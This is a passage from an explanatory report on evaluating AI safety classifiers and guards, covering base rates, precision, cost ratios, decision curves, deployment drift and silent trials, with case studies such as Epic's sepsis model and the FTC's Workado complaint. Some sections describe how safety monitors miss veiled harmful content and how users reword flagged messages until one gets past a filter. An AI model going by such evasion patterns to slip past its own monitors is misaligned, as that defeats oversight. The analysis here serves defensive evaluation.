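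Benchmark scores also support some comparisons between classifiers. In the test of 14 guards, gpt-oss-safeguard caught more of the harmful items than MetaHateBERT and flagged fewer of the harmless ones, and it caught more on both of the main data sources. A deployer choosing between those two for similar content can reject MetaHateBERT without a theory of harm. The sceptics are right to doubt close rankings and claims that a classifier detects harm in general, but they go too far if they reject every claim about capability.

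The narrower claim leaves out much of what readers want to know. It doesn't establish that the forum's policy is good or that A will do as well on new messages. Readers also can't use it to rank A against a classifier tested under another policy, which is a problem for buyers, who often have to choose between products whose developers define harm differently.

A claim can also be accurate but nearly useless. An evaluator could correctly report that Qwen Guard flagged 80% of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, but a deployer who wanted Perspective's scores could use Perspective directly. Likewise, a deception detector may be excellent at spotting role-played lies, but a developer worried about strategic deception would still not know whether to rely on it.

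## How the frequency of harmful content and the cost of errors change the verdict

Suppose the evaluator resolves every doubt about the labels, and classifier A catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. Whether a deployer should use A still depends on how common harmful messages are in the deployer's traffic and how much worse it is to miss a harmful message than to flag a harmless one. The evaluator's test can't provide either figure, because the evaluator chose to make half the items harmful and counted every error equally.

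### Precision when harm is rare

Prevalence is the share of items that are harmful. It was 50% in A's test but is likely to be much lower on a working service. The table shows A's results on a million messages if 1 in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

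Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged messages are harmful, so A's precision is 8.3%, compared with 98.9% in the test.

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any prevalence. Let π be the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. A share πd of all messages is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

Precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

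A's precision is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) = 8.3%. With 1 harmful message in 100, it would be 48%, and with 1 in 10,000 it would be 0.9%. When harm is rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching the remaining harmful messages. Catching every harmful message would raise A's precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting its false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

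*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same calculation for software that uses computer logs to detect break-ins. In its hypothetical example, a small office's computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. A's false alarm rate is a thousand times higher, and only about 1 in 560 of its alarms would be real in that office.

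Axelsson was mainly worried about the person who has to respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He knew of no such studies in computer security. His worry applies to moderators who read A's flags, but not to software that blocks messages automatically, where the errors instead harm the people who sent the 9,990 harmless messages.

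A is still useful despite its low precision. A moderator who read the 10,890 messages A flagged would find 900 harmful ones, compared with about 11 in the same number of messages chosen at random. The deployer can also respond to a flag with something milder than a block. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. It proposes policies based on waiting before responding.

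Another option is to send flagged messages to a second classifier. If it had the same error rates as A and its mistakes were unrelated to A's, the pair would catch 810 harmful messages and raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 89%. But two classifiers trained on similar data will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

### What 1,000 harmless test items can show

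The figure of 9,990 false alarms is correct only if A's false-alarm rate is exactly 1%. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, so A could raise roughly 4,800 to 18,300 false alarms per million messages. Its precision would be about 16% with the fewest false alarms and 5% with the most. Uncertainty about the detection rate matters much less here, because detecting 92% of harmful messages instead of 88% would catch only 40 more.

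An evaluator who expects harmful content to be rare in deployment should therefore test many more harmless items. If A had raised 100 false alarms on 10,000 harmless items, the interval for its false alarm rate would be about 0.8% to 1.2%.

A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An evaluator who sees no false alarms in n items can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

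*Safety Reconstructed* tested its guard, LLaDA-Guard, on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attempts to hijack a model. The guard flagged none of them. The published percentages imply that the set has 339 prompts, so the true false-alarm rate on such prompts could be as high as 0.9%. At that rate, the guard would raise about 8,800 false alarms per million messages. Ordinary messages contain fewer suspicious words and may cause fewer false alarms, but this test can't show how many fewer. An evaluator would need to test 3,000 harmless items without an error to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, and 300,000 to support the rate of 1 in 100,000 in Axelsson's example.

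The rule also applies to misses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tests classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, and sets one of its thresholds at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so the classifier misses none of them. But with 100 harmful items, up to 3% of new ones could still score below the threshold. That would be up to 30 of the 1,000 harmful messages in a million.

### Comparing A with a stricter classifier and with no filter

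To choose between classifiers, a deployer can add up the cost of their errors. The expected cost per message is:

π × (1 − d) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × f × cost of a false alarm

Only the ratio of the two costs affects which option has the lowest cost. Let r be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, so that if a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs r. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula and argues that evaluators should judge classifiers by the consequences of the decisions they lead to.

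Suppose the deployer can also buy classifier B, which catches 70% of harmful messages and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. (This is a new B, not the rival in the certification example.) With 1 harmful message in 1,000, a million messages would cost the following:

| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000r |
| Classifier A | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 100r + 9,990 |
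| Classifier B | 700 | 300 | 999 | 300r + 999 |

No filter and B have the same weighted error total when 1,000r = 300r + 999, so r is about 1.4. B and A have the same total when 300r + 999 = 100r + 9,990, so r is about 45. No filter therefore gives the lowest total when r is below about 1.4, B when r is between about 1.4 and 45, and A when r is above about 45.

| Cost ratio r | No filter | Classifier A | Classifier B |
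|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,090 | 1,299 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,990 | 3,999 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 11,990 | 6,999 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 19,990 | 30,999 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, using A is worse than having no filter. A stops 900 harmful messages, which justifies at most 9,000 false alarms, but it raises 9,990. A is better than no filter only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

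Prevalence can reverse the choice even if both classifiers and the cost ratio stay the same.

| Prevalence | No filter is cheapest below | A is cheapest above | Cheapest at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | r = 0.14 | r = 4.5 | Classifier A |
| 1 in 1,000 | r = 1.4 | r = 45 | Classifier B |
| 1 in 10,000 | r = 14 | r = 450 | No filter |

The boundaries are also imprecise. The value of r at which A becomes preferable to B ranges from about 19 to 87 across the 95% interval for A's false alarm rate, even if B's rates are exact. A deployer with an r of 10 would still choose B, but one with an r of 50 would need a larger test of A to choose between them.

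*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three real classifiers on medical questions. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, with false alarm rates of 6.4% and 1.3%. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% but had almost no false alarms. If 1 question in 1,000 were harmful, ShieldGemma would be a better choice than OpenAI's service only if r, the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm, were above about 25. Llama Guard could be better than ShieldGemma only if r were above about 2,500. A deployer could therefore reject Llama Guard for this use with only a rough estimate of r, but would need a better estimate to choose between the other two.

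### Similar accuracy at different operating points

Accuracy hides these differences. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for this kind of classifier, with a share of more than 50%. Flores and colleagues also show that accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight. On the million messages above, A would be 99.0% accurate and B 99.87%, but allowing every message through would be 99.9% accurate, because only the 1,000 harmful messages would be misclassified.

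Accuracy on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless leads to the opposite problem. It gives one percentage point of detection the same weight as one point of false alarms, but in the million messages, a point of detection is 10 messages and a point of false alarms is 9,990. A deployer who picks the classifier with the highest accuracy on such a test is therefore acting as if r were 999. The Youden index, which *Beyond Red-Teaming* uses to choose its "optimal" threshold, has the same effect because it gives equal weight to the detection rate and the share of harmless items let through.

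In *HazardAuditor*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a guard of the same name with other models. They trained the guard to judge whether AI agents that use browsers, files and other software are behaving safely. They point out that similar accuracy can come from "markedly different safety operating points". On ATBench, a test set of recorded agent runs, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash and the guard PolyGuard were within two points of each other in accuracy. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published scores, and the last two rows assume a million runs, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe.

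| | Gemini 3 Flash | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| Detection rate | 52.0% | 87.6% |
| False alarm rate | about 0.8% | about 40% |
| Unsafe runs caught | 520 | 876 |
| False alarms | about 8,000 | about 400,000 |

If half of the runs were unsafe, as in the test, PolyGuard would be the better choice whenever r was above about 1.1. With 1 unsafe run in 1,000, r would have to exceed about 1,100. Gemini's 0.8% false alarm rate is also uncertain. The published detection rates are consistent with a test of 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs. If that was the test size, the 0.8% comes from two false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.9%.

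HazardAuditor's accuracy on ATBench was 88.4%, but readers can't work out its false positive and false negative rates from the precision, recall and F1 reported alongside it. The F1 is lower than both the precision and the recall, which is impossible for a single class, so these scores must be averages over the safe and unsafe classes.

Feng and colleagues do give counts for another test, with 3,200 safe and 3,200 unsafe requests. HazardAuditor rejected 108 of the safe requests and missed 596 of the unsafe ones. Misses were its more common error in this test, but with 1 unsafe request in 1,000 and the same error rates, it would raise about 34,000 false alarms per million requests and miss about 190 unsafe ones. Its precision would fall from 96.0% to 2.4%, and it would be better than no filter only if r were above about 41.

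### What the comparison assumes

These calculations assume that the classifier's error rates are the same in use as in the test, but they may differ. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false alarm rate of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set.

They also assume that all misses are equally harmful and that all false alarms are equally harmful. A missed threat of violence is usually worse than a missed insult, so a deployer may need a separate r for each category. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after content is flagged.

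The cost of having no filter is calculated as if every harmful message did its full harm. That may be wrong for a chatbot, which refuses many dangerous requests itself. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four guards on requests that a model had answered or refused. In each of eight categories of harm, the guards together were 1.13 to 1.88 times as likely to catch a request the model had refused as one it had answered.

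Suppose a chatbot would refuse 500 of the 1,000 harmful requests anyway, and A catches 480 of those and 420 of the other 500. A's detection rate is still 90%, but it prevents only 420 harmful answers. A is then better than no filter only when r is above about 24, up from 11.

Adding up errors also assumes that the decision about one message doesn't affect another. Flores and colleagues treat a fixed review capacity as a different kind of problem. If moderators can read only 1,000 flags and choose them at random, they will find about 83 harmful messages among A's flags and about 412 among B's. B is then the better choice no matter how bad a miss is, unless A's scores help the moderators pick out the worst messages.

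The formula also leaves out the cost of running the classifier on every message. HazardAuditor takes about 3.1 seconds to reach a decision because it writes an analysis first. A version without the analysis takes 0.3 seconds but flags about 59% of safe runs, compared with 12% for the full version. Feng and colleagues consider the fast version suitable only for choosing which runs need a closer look.

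Finally, the comparison fixes each classifier's threshold. At a higher threshold, A would flag fewer messages, and at an r of 10 it might cost less than no filter, or even less than B. Readers can't tell from a report that gives results at only one threshold for each classifier.

### Decision curves

Few deployers will know their cost ratio exactly. Doctors have the same difficulty when they decide how many unnecessary biopsies are worth doing to find one cancer. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method that compares tests over a range of answers to that question.

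The method starts from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. For a deployer, it is the lowest chance of harm that justifies acting on a message. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains, acting makes sense when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. If p is the chance that a message is harmful, this means p × r > 1 − p, so the threshold probability is 1 / (1 + r). A deployer can estimate it by asking how many flags a moderator should be willing to read to find one harmful message. If the answer is 11, the threshold probability is 1 in 11, or 9.1%, and r is 10. A's precision is 8.3%, so its flags on average fall just short of the threshold.

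The next step is to calculate the net benefit:

Net benefit = πd − (1 − π)f / r

The first term is the number of harmful messages the classifier catches, and the second subtracts the false alarms, converted to the same unit. When r is 10, B's net benefit per million messages is 700 − 999/10, or about 600, so B is worth as much as a filter that catches 600 harmful messages with no false alarms. The decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with lines for acting on every message and on no messages. The table gives some points on the curves, per million messages.

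| Threshold probability | r | Classifier A | Classifier B | Flag everything | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2 | −4,095 | 201 | −498,500 | 0 |
| 9.1% | 10 | −99 | 600 | −98,900 | 0 |
| 4.8% | 20 | 401 | 650 | −48,950 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 799 | 690 | −9,091 | 0 |

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) applies the method to an invented study of 100 men who might have prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumour. A new blood marker would send 72 men for a biopsy and find 22 of the tumours. For a doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one tumour, a biopsy of every man is better than using the marker, with a net benefit of 16.7 per 100 men compared with 16.4. For a doctor willing to do only five, the marker is better, at 9.5 compared with 6.25. The marker's detection rate is 88% in both cases, so neither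 doctor could make the right choice from that figure alone.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, say that a test can be recommended if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. Somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable. In the prostate example, a urologist rules out thresholds below 5% partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Deployers could use their own complaint and appeal records to help decide which thresholds to rule out.

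Vickers and colleagues also argue that the best choice is generally the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its lead isn't statistically significant. For example, somebody hurrying home should take the bus that averages 30 minutes over the one that averages 35. They think confidence intervals are useful for deciding whether to do more research. This distinction is useful to a deployer who has to choose a filter now but can test it further later.

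### Conditional recommendations

A's error rates alone can't support a recommendation, because A is the best of the three options for some deployers and the worst for others. They can support a conditional recommendation if the evaluator also states how common harmful messages are and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. For example, an evaluator could recommend B over both A and no filter for services where about 1 message in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is between 1.4 and 45 times as bad as a false alarm, provided the error rates hold there.

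This partly supports evaluators who want to leave the decision to the deployer. But the deployer can do the calculation only if the report gives both error rates and the counts behind them.

Evaluators who want to argue from their results to a decision can do most of the calculation for the reader. A small company may not know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but it can probably say whether a miss is more than 45 times as bad.

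Prevalence is harder to estimate. If the company labelled 3,000 random messages and found 3 harmful ones, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. But if r is 10, B would be the cheapest option across that whole range, so even an imprecise estimate can be enough to decide.

A would pass and B would fail a certification standard with the 89% minimum detection rate from the earlier example, even though B's errors have a much lower total cost when r is 10. A standard could instead set different limits for different kinds of service, or leave prevalence to a later stage, as the UK scheme does.

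The sceptics can point out that small labelling errors matter more when harm is rare. Suppose that 5 of A's 10 false alarms were harmful messages that the labellers had wrongly marked as harmless. Correcting those labels would lower A's false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.5%, and A would be better than no filter whenever r was above about 5.6 instead of 11. Correcting 5 of the 2,000 labels would therefore reverse the decision of a deployer with an r of 10 who was choosing between A and no filter.

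## How far test results carry over to live traffic

A deployer can choose between classifier A, classifier B and no filter by cost only if the classifiers make errors at the same rates on live traffic as they did in their tests. A caught 900 of 1,000 harmful test items. An evaluator could use that result to make a claim about any of three things:

- **These test items.** A catches 90% of them, and nobody needs statistics to say so.
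- **Similar items.** The 95% interval for A's detection rate, 88% to 92%, applies to harmful items collected in the same way.
- **A deployer's live traffic.** The test alone gives no figure for this, and it is what the deployer needs to know.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally define two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test items, while generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. Evaluators often report a single percentage without saying which they mean.

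Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy have different margins of error. If A always gives the same verdict on the same item, its benchmark accuracy has no margin of error, because A would catch the same 900 items again. The interval from 88% to 92% applies to its generalised accuracy, since another 1,000 items might have been slightly easier or harder. A guard built on a language model can give different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next, so even its benchmark accuracy is a little uncertain.

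NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Suppose A catches 900 of its 1,000 harmful test items and a rival catches 910, so the rival is certainly better on those items. Suppose also that the two disagree on 50 of them, with the rival right on 30 and A right on 20. Two classifiers with equal generalised accuracy would split 50 disagreements at least that unevenly about one time in five.

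Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a statistical model that gives each test question a difficulty and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, their method gave accuracy estimates similar to those from a simple average, with narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions. It also separates differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question, which helps an evaluator decide how to improve a test. Running the test again reduces the uncertainty from inconsistent answers, but only adding questions reduces the uncertainty from varied difficulty.

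None of these calculations establishes how A will perform on live traffic, because they all assume that the test items are a random sample of the population being measured. If the harmful items used to test A came from public prompt collections, the results apply only to the kind of prompt found in such collections. The interval would be the same for a gardening forum and a video site, although A might perform very differently on each.

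NIST's ARIA programme measures live performance separately. It has three tiers: model testing, red-teaming and field testing, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that a growing number of field reports show a gap between benchmark results and results in use, though they were writing about AI agents rather than classifiers.

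### Four reasons for a gap

**Contamination.** A classifier may have been trained on some of the test items. Suppose A's training data included 400 of the 1,000 harmful items, and A learned to flag all 400. It then caught only 500 of the other 600, or 83%, which is a better guide to new items than its overall 90%. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), one guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 unseen ones. The unseen prompts were also of a different kind, so contamination may explain only part of the fall. To isolate the effect of contamination, an evaluator would have to write new items by the same method as the old ones.

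**A different mix of easy and hard cases.** A medical test that separates very sick people from healthy ones may do much worse on patients with early or ambiguous symptoms. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, and medical researchers call it spectrum bias. The table shows how it could affect A, using an invented breakdown that adds up to A's original results.

| Kind of item | Number in the test | Flagged | Rate |
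|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and blatant | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Harmful but veiled | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| Harmless and ordinary | 950 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Harmless but close to the line | 50 | 5 | 10% |

On a support forum for victims of abuse, 70% of the harmful messages might be veiled, and 20% of the harmless ones might describe violence. A's detection rate would then be 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 58% = 70%, and its false alarm rate would be about 2.4%. If 1 message in 1,000 were harmful, A's precision would be 2.8% instead of 8.3%. A's false alarm rate can also be lower in live traffic than in testing. On a forum where only 1% of harmless messages are borderline, it would fall to about 0.6%.

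Unlike prevalence, spectrum bias changes the detection rate and false alarm rate. It is easier to correct than the other causes. If the evaluator publishes results for each kind of item, a deployer can label a sample of its own messages, estimate the mix and recalculate the rates as above. The correction fails if A's rate for "veiled" messages on the deployer's site differs from its rate in the test.

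Traffic changes over time with the news, the users and the product. *RAW* (2026), a study of how people react when deployed chatbots refuse a request, uses conversation logs in which the overall refusal rate tripled during the collection period. A rate measured in one month of such logs could be badly wrong for another month.

A person whose message is flagged by A can reword it and send it again, which a fixed test set doesn't measure. If A had a 90% chance of catching each version independently, someone who tried five versions would get at least one past it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The true figure could be lower if A catches every version for the same reason, or higher if the person learns from each attempt. Over months, the people who keep sending harmful messages will increasingly be those who know what A misses.

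### Classifiers that depend on another model

Some classifiers take an embedding as input instead of the text itself. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text. This approach needs little extra computation because the language model has already done most of the processing, but an update to that model can change the numbers while the classifier stays the same.

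Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such changes. They used two Qwen models to convert 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, to embeddings. They trained a simple classifier on 7,000 of the comments and tested it on 2,000 others, where it reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. Then they added random noise to the test embeddings without changing the classifier. At a noise level of 0.028, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

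The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had confidence scores above 0.8. A deployer who monitored average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

The noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as a shift of about 1 degree, or 2% of the embedding's length. But their main method adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the total is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, or 60% of the embedding's length, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. At noise levels below 0.01, which by the same calculation is a turn of about 17 degrees, the AUC fell by less than 5%.

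The experiment therefore shows that a large random shift can make this kind of classifier useless without an obvious warning, but not that a tiny one can. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their noise, and they leave the size of real shifts as an open question. Running an old classifier on embeddings from the model's successor would measure the effect of a real update more directly. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such classifiers with every model update. A deployer could at least retest after each one, since nobody yet knows which updates are safe.

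### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have compared test results with live results more thoroughly than most deployers of safety classifiers. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. When outsiders tested it, its AUC ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

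One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model can score well on past records by detecting that suspicion and still be of little help on the ward.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The researchers compared the sites at whatever threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published specificities.

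| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model's ability to rank patients carried over well, but its operating point did not. Three of the four sites matched or beat the AUC range of 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even though both sites had tuned the same product. Safety classifiers' thresholds may need the same local adjustment, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a published threshold will produce the published rates.

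The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, but the table counts each patient's stay once. When Wong and colleagues counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision was 2% to 4% and the detection rate was 25% to 44%. A safety classifier's results can likewise differ between single messages and whole conversations, so a deployer who reviews single messages needs results measured per message.

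On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if a blood count wasn't yet available, which excluded 30.1% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all of them. A moderation filter that skips images or very long messages would similarly miss any harmful content in them, and its detection rate on the items it does score wouldn't include those misses.

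### Silent trials

When the four health systems switched to the second version, they kept the first running in the background, where it scored the same patients without sending alerts. The researchers compared both versions on these live patients, and the second did better at every site and every threshold.

A deployer can run a silent trial, or shadow deployment, by letting classifier A score live messages for a few weeks without blocking any. Staff then label a random sample of the messages A would have flagged, to estimate its precision, and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many it misses. Because the software stores the scores, staff can also try different thresholds afterwards.

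A silent trial runs classifier A on the deployer's own mix of messages without blocking any of them. These messages are too new to have been in A's training data. But the trial can't show how people will adapt once A starts blocking messages. If another filter is already removing messages, the trial may include only what that filter lets through.

The hardest part is finding the harmful messages that the classifier misses. Hospitals usually learn which patients developed sepsis, whether or not the model flagged them, but a harmful message that nobody flags or reports may never be discovered. In the example with 1 harmful message in 1,000, A leaves 989,110 messages unflagged, and 100 of them are harmful. Staff would have to read about 9,900 unflagged messages, on average, to find one harmful message.

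A smaller sample can be almost useless for estimating A's detection rate. If staff read 3,000 unflagged messages and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of all unflagged messages, or about 989, could still be harmful. A's detection rate could then be anywhere from 48% to nearly 100%.

Staff can use their time better by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, provided they adjust for this when they estimate the total. This helps only if the misses scored near the threshold. Reading unflagged messages also means reading many innocent people's private conversations. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists privacy among the barriers to checking AI systems in use.

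### What a production flag rate can show

Anthropic has published some of the few production figures for a safety classifier. The 2026 sequel to *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a silent trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A classifier that needs little compute and reads Claude's internal activity sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier for further checking. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with a figure of 0.38% for the 2025 system.

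Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas the paper's figure covers all queries. The difference hardly matters for false alarms, because even if every flag was a mistake, the system wrongly flagged only about 1 harmless query in 2,000. This is strong evidence because it comes from a month of real traffic, and it puts the false alarm rate at no more than a twentieth of A's.

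The same figure shows almost nothing about misses. A flag rate adds correct flags and false alarms together:

Flag rate = πd + (1 − π)f

The published flag rate therefore depends on the prevalence, the detection rate and the false alarm rate, all of which are unknown. Each row of the table below describes a hypothetical set of one million queries, of which 500 (0.05%) are flagged.

| Harmful queries | Caught | False alarms | Detection rate |
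|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | Not defined |
| 50 | 45 | 455 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 450 | 50 | 9% |

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is ambiguous for the same reason. The new system may raise fewer false alarms, miss more harmful queries or have received different traffic. Anthropic's separate red-teaming results make it less likely that the system misses more harmful queries, but hired testers don't send the same mix of requests as real users. Labelling some of the flagged queries would have separated false alarms from correct flags. Finding misses would also have required labelling a sample of unflagged queries, including some of the 94.5% that never reached the second classifier.

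Production evidence can be even vaguer. *SIRF* (2026) describes a content-risk model that has run for several months in two online services. For compliance reasons, it leaves out absolute volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals, and it presents the deployment as a sign that the system works "rather than measuring an effect size". That description is fair, because readers learn that the system can run at scale but can't use the results to predict its error rates elsewhere.

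### Monitoring for drift after launch

The results of a silent trial also go out of date, so a deployer has to keep checking after launch. Participants in NIST's workshops complained of a lack of standards for this work, and one said that it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". The number of blocked messages is easy to track, but if A doesn't recognise a new kind of harm, it lets those messages through and the number stays the same.

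Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose a way to notice when a classifier misses harm without labelling every message. Their software, trained on examples labelled under the deployer's policy, uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong. It has separate estimators for "safe" verdicts, where an error means missed harm, and "unsafe" verdicts, where an error means blocking something harmless. A sustained rise in likely errors triggers an alarm.

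To test the alarm, they fed the classifier Llama Guard 3 a stream of items from a public dataset. After 2,000 ordinary items, they gradually added items from a category of harm that the estimators had not seen in training, until it made up 30% of the stream. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of the stream. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no new category.

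A simpler monitor, which only tracked changes in the classifier's scores, also detected all 100. It was slightly slower, typically raising the alarm at 13.4% of traffic, but it raised no false alarms in 90 runs, so a deployer might prefer it. Neither result shows that a monitor would detect a small problem. On a service where 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, a new kind of abuse making up 1% of traffic would be serious, but far below the levels at which these alarms typically went off.

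After an alarm, the deployer labels some recent items and updates the estimators. The researchers counted a case as repaired if the detection rate was then no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the change. With a limited labelling budget, the update met this standard in 79 of 100 cases and took a median of 600 labels. It improved the measured detection rate in only 44 of those 79 cases. The other 35 counted as repaired because their detection rate was still within the allowed range.

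The software can also overturn verdicts it flags as wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, it caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items the classifiers had missed. Where it caught 81%, it also raised the classifier's false alarm rate from 1.8% to 8.8%. In a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, that would increase false alarms from about 18,000 to about 88,000.

Reading the classifier's internal state matters because many of the items it misses score far below the threshold. Sandoval and Topcu found that a version of the method that used only the classifier's scores caught far fewer of the missed items. Staff who read only messages just below the threshold would overlook many of the same items. Deployers who rent a classifier through an online service usually can't see its internal state, so they can't use the full method.

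Sandoval and Topcu simulated all of these changes and did not test the method on live traffic. When they introduced several new categories one after another, the alarm failed to go off for two of them, fraud and material harm, because the monitor had already adjusted to the earlier ones. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any items, so the researchers couldn't confirm whether those changes were harmless. A deployer using such a monitor should therefore keep labelling a random sample of traffic even when no alarm has gone off.

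## How readers take the claims, and who answers for overstatement

The qualifications in a report help deployers only if other people include them when they repeat the result. Classifier A's evaluator might write that A caught 90% of 1,000 test items at a 1% false alarm rate, and A's vendor might shorten this to "90% effective" in an advertisement. A buyer who sees only the advertisement learns nothing about the test items, the threshold or the false alarms. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, has dealt with a real case like this.

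### The Workado case

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector of AI-written text to marketers, students and other writers. From about November 2022 to June 2024, it advertised the detector as 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some versions, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also claimed to have trained the detector on material that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

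According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published separate test results for academic text, non-academic text and a mixture. Workado advertised the academic figure to people who mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing.

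| Published result | What it measures |
|---|---|
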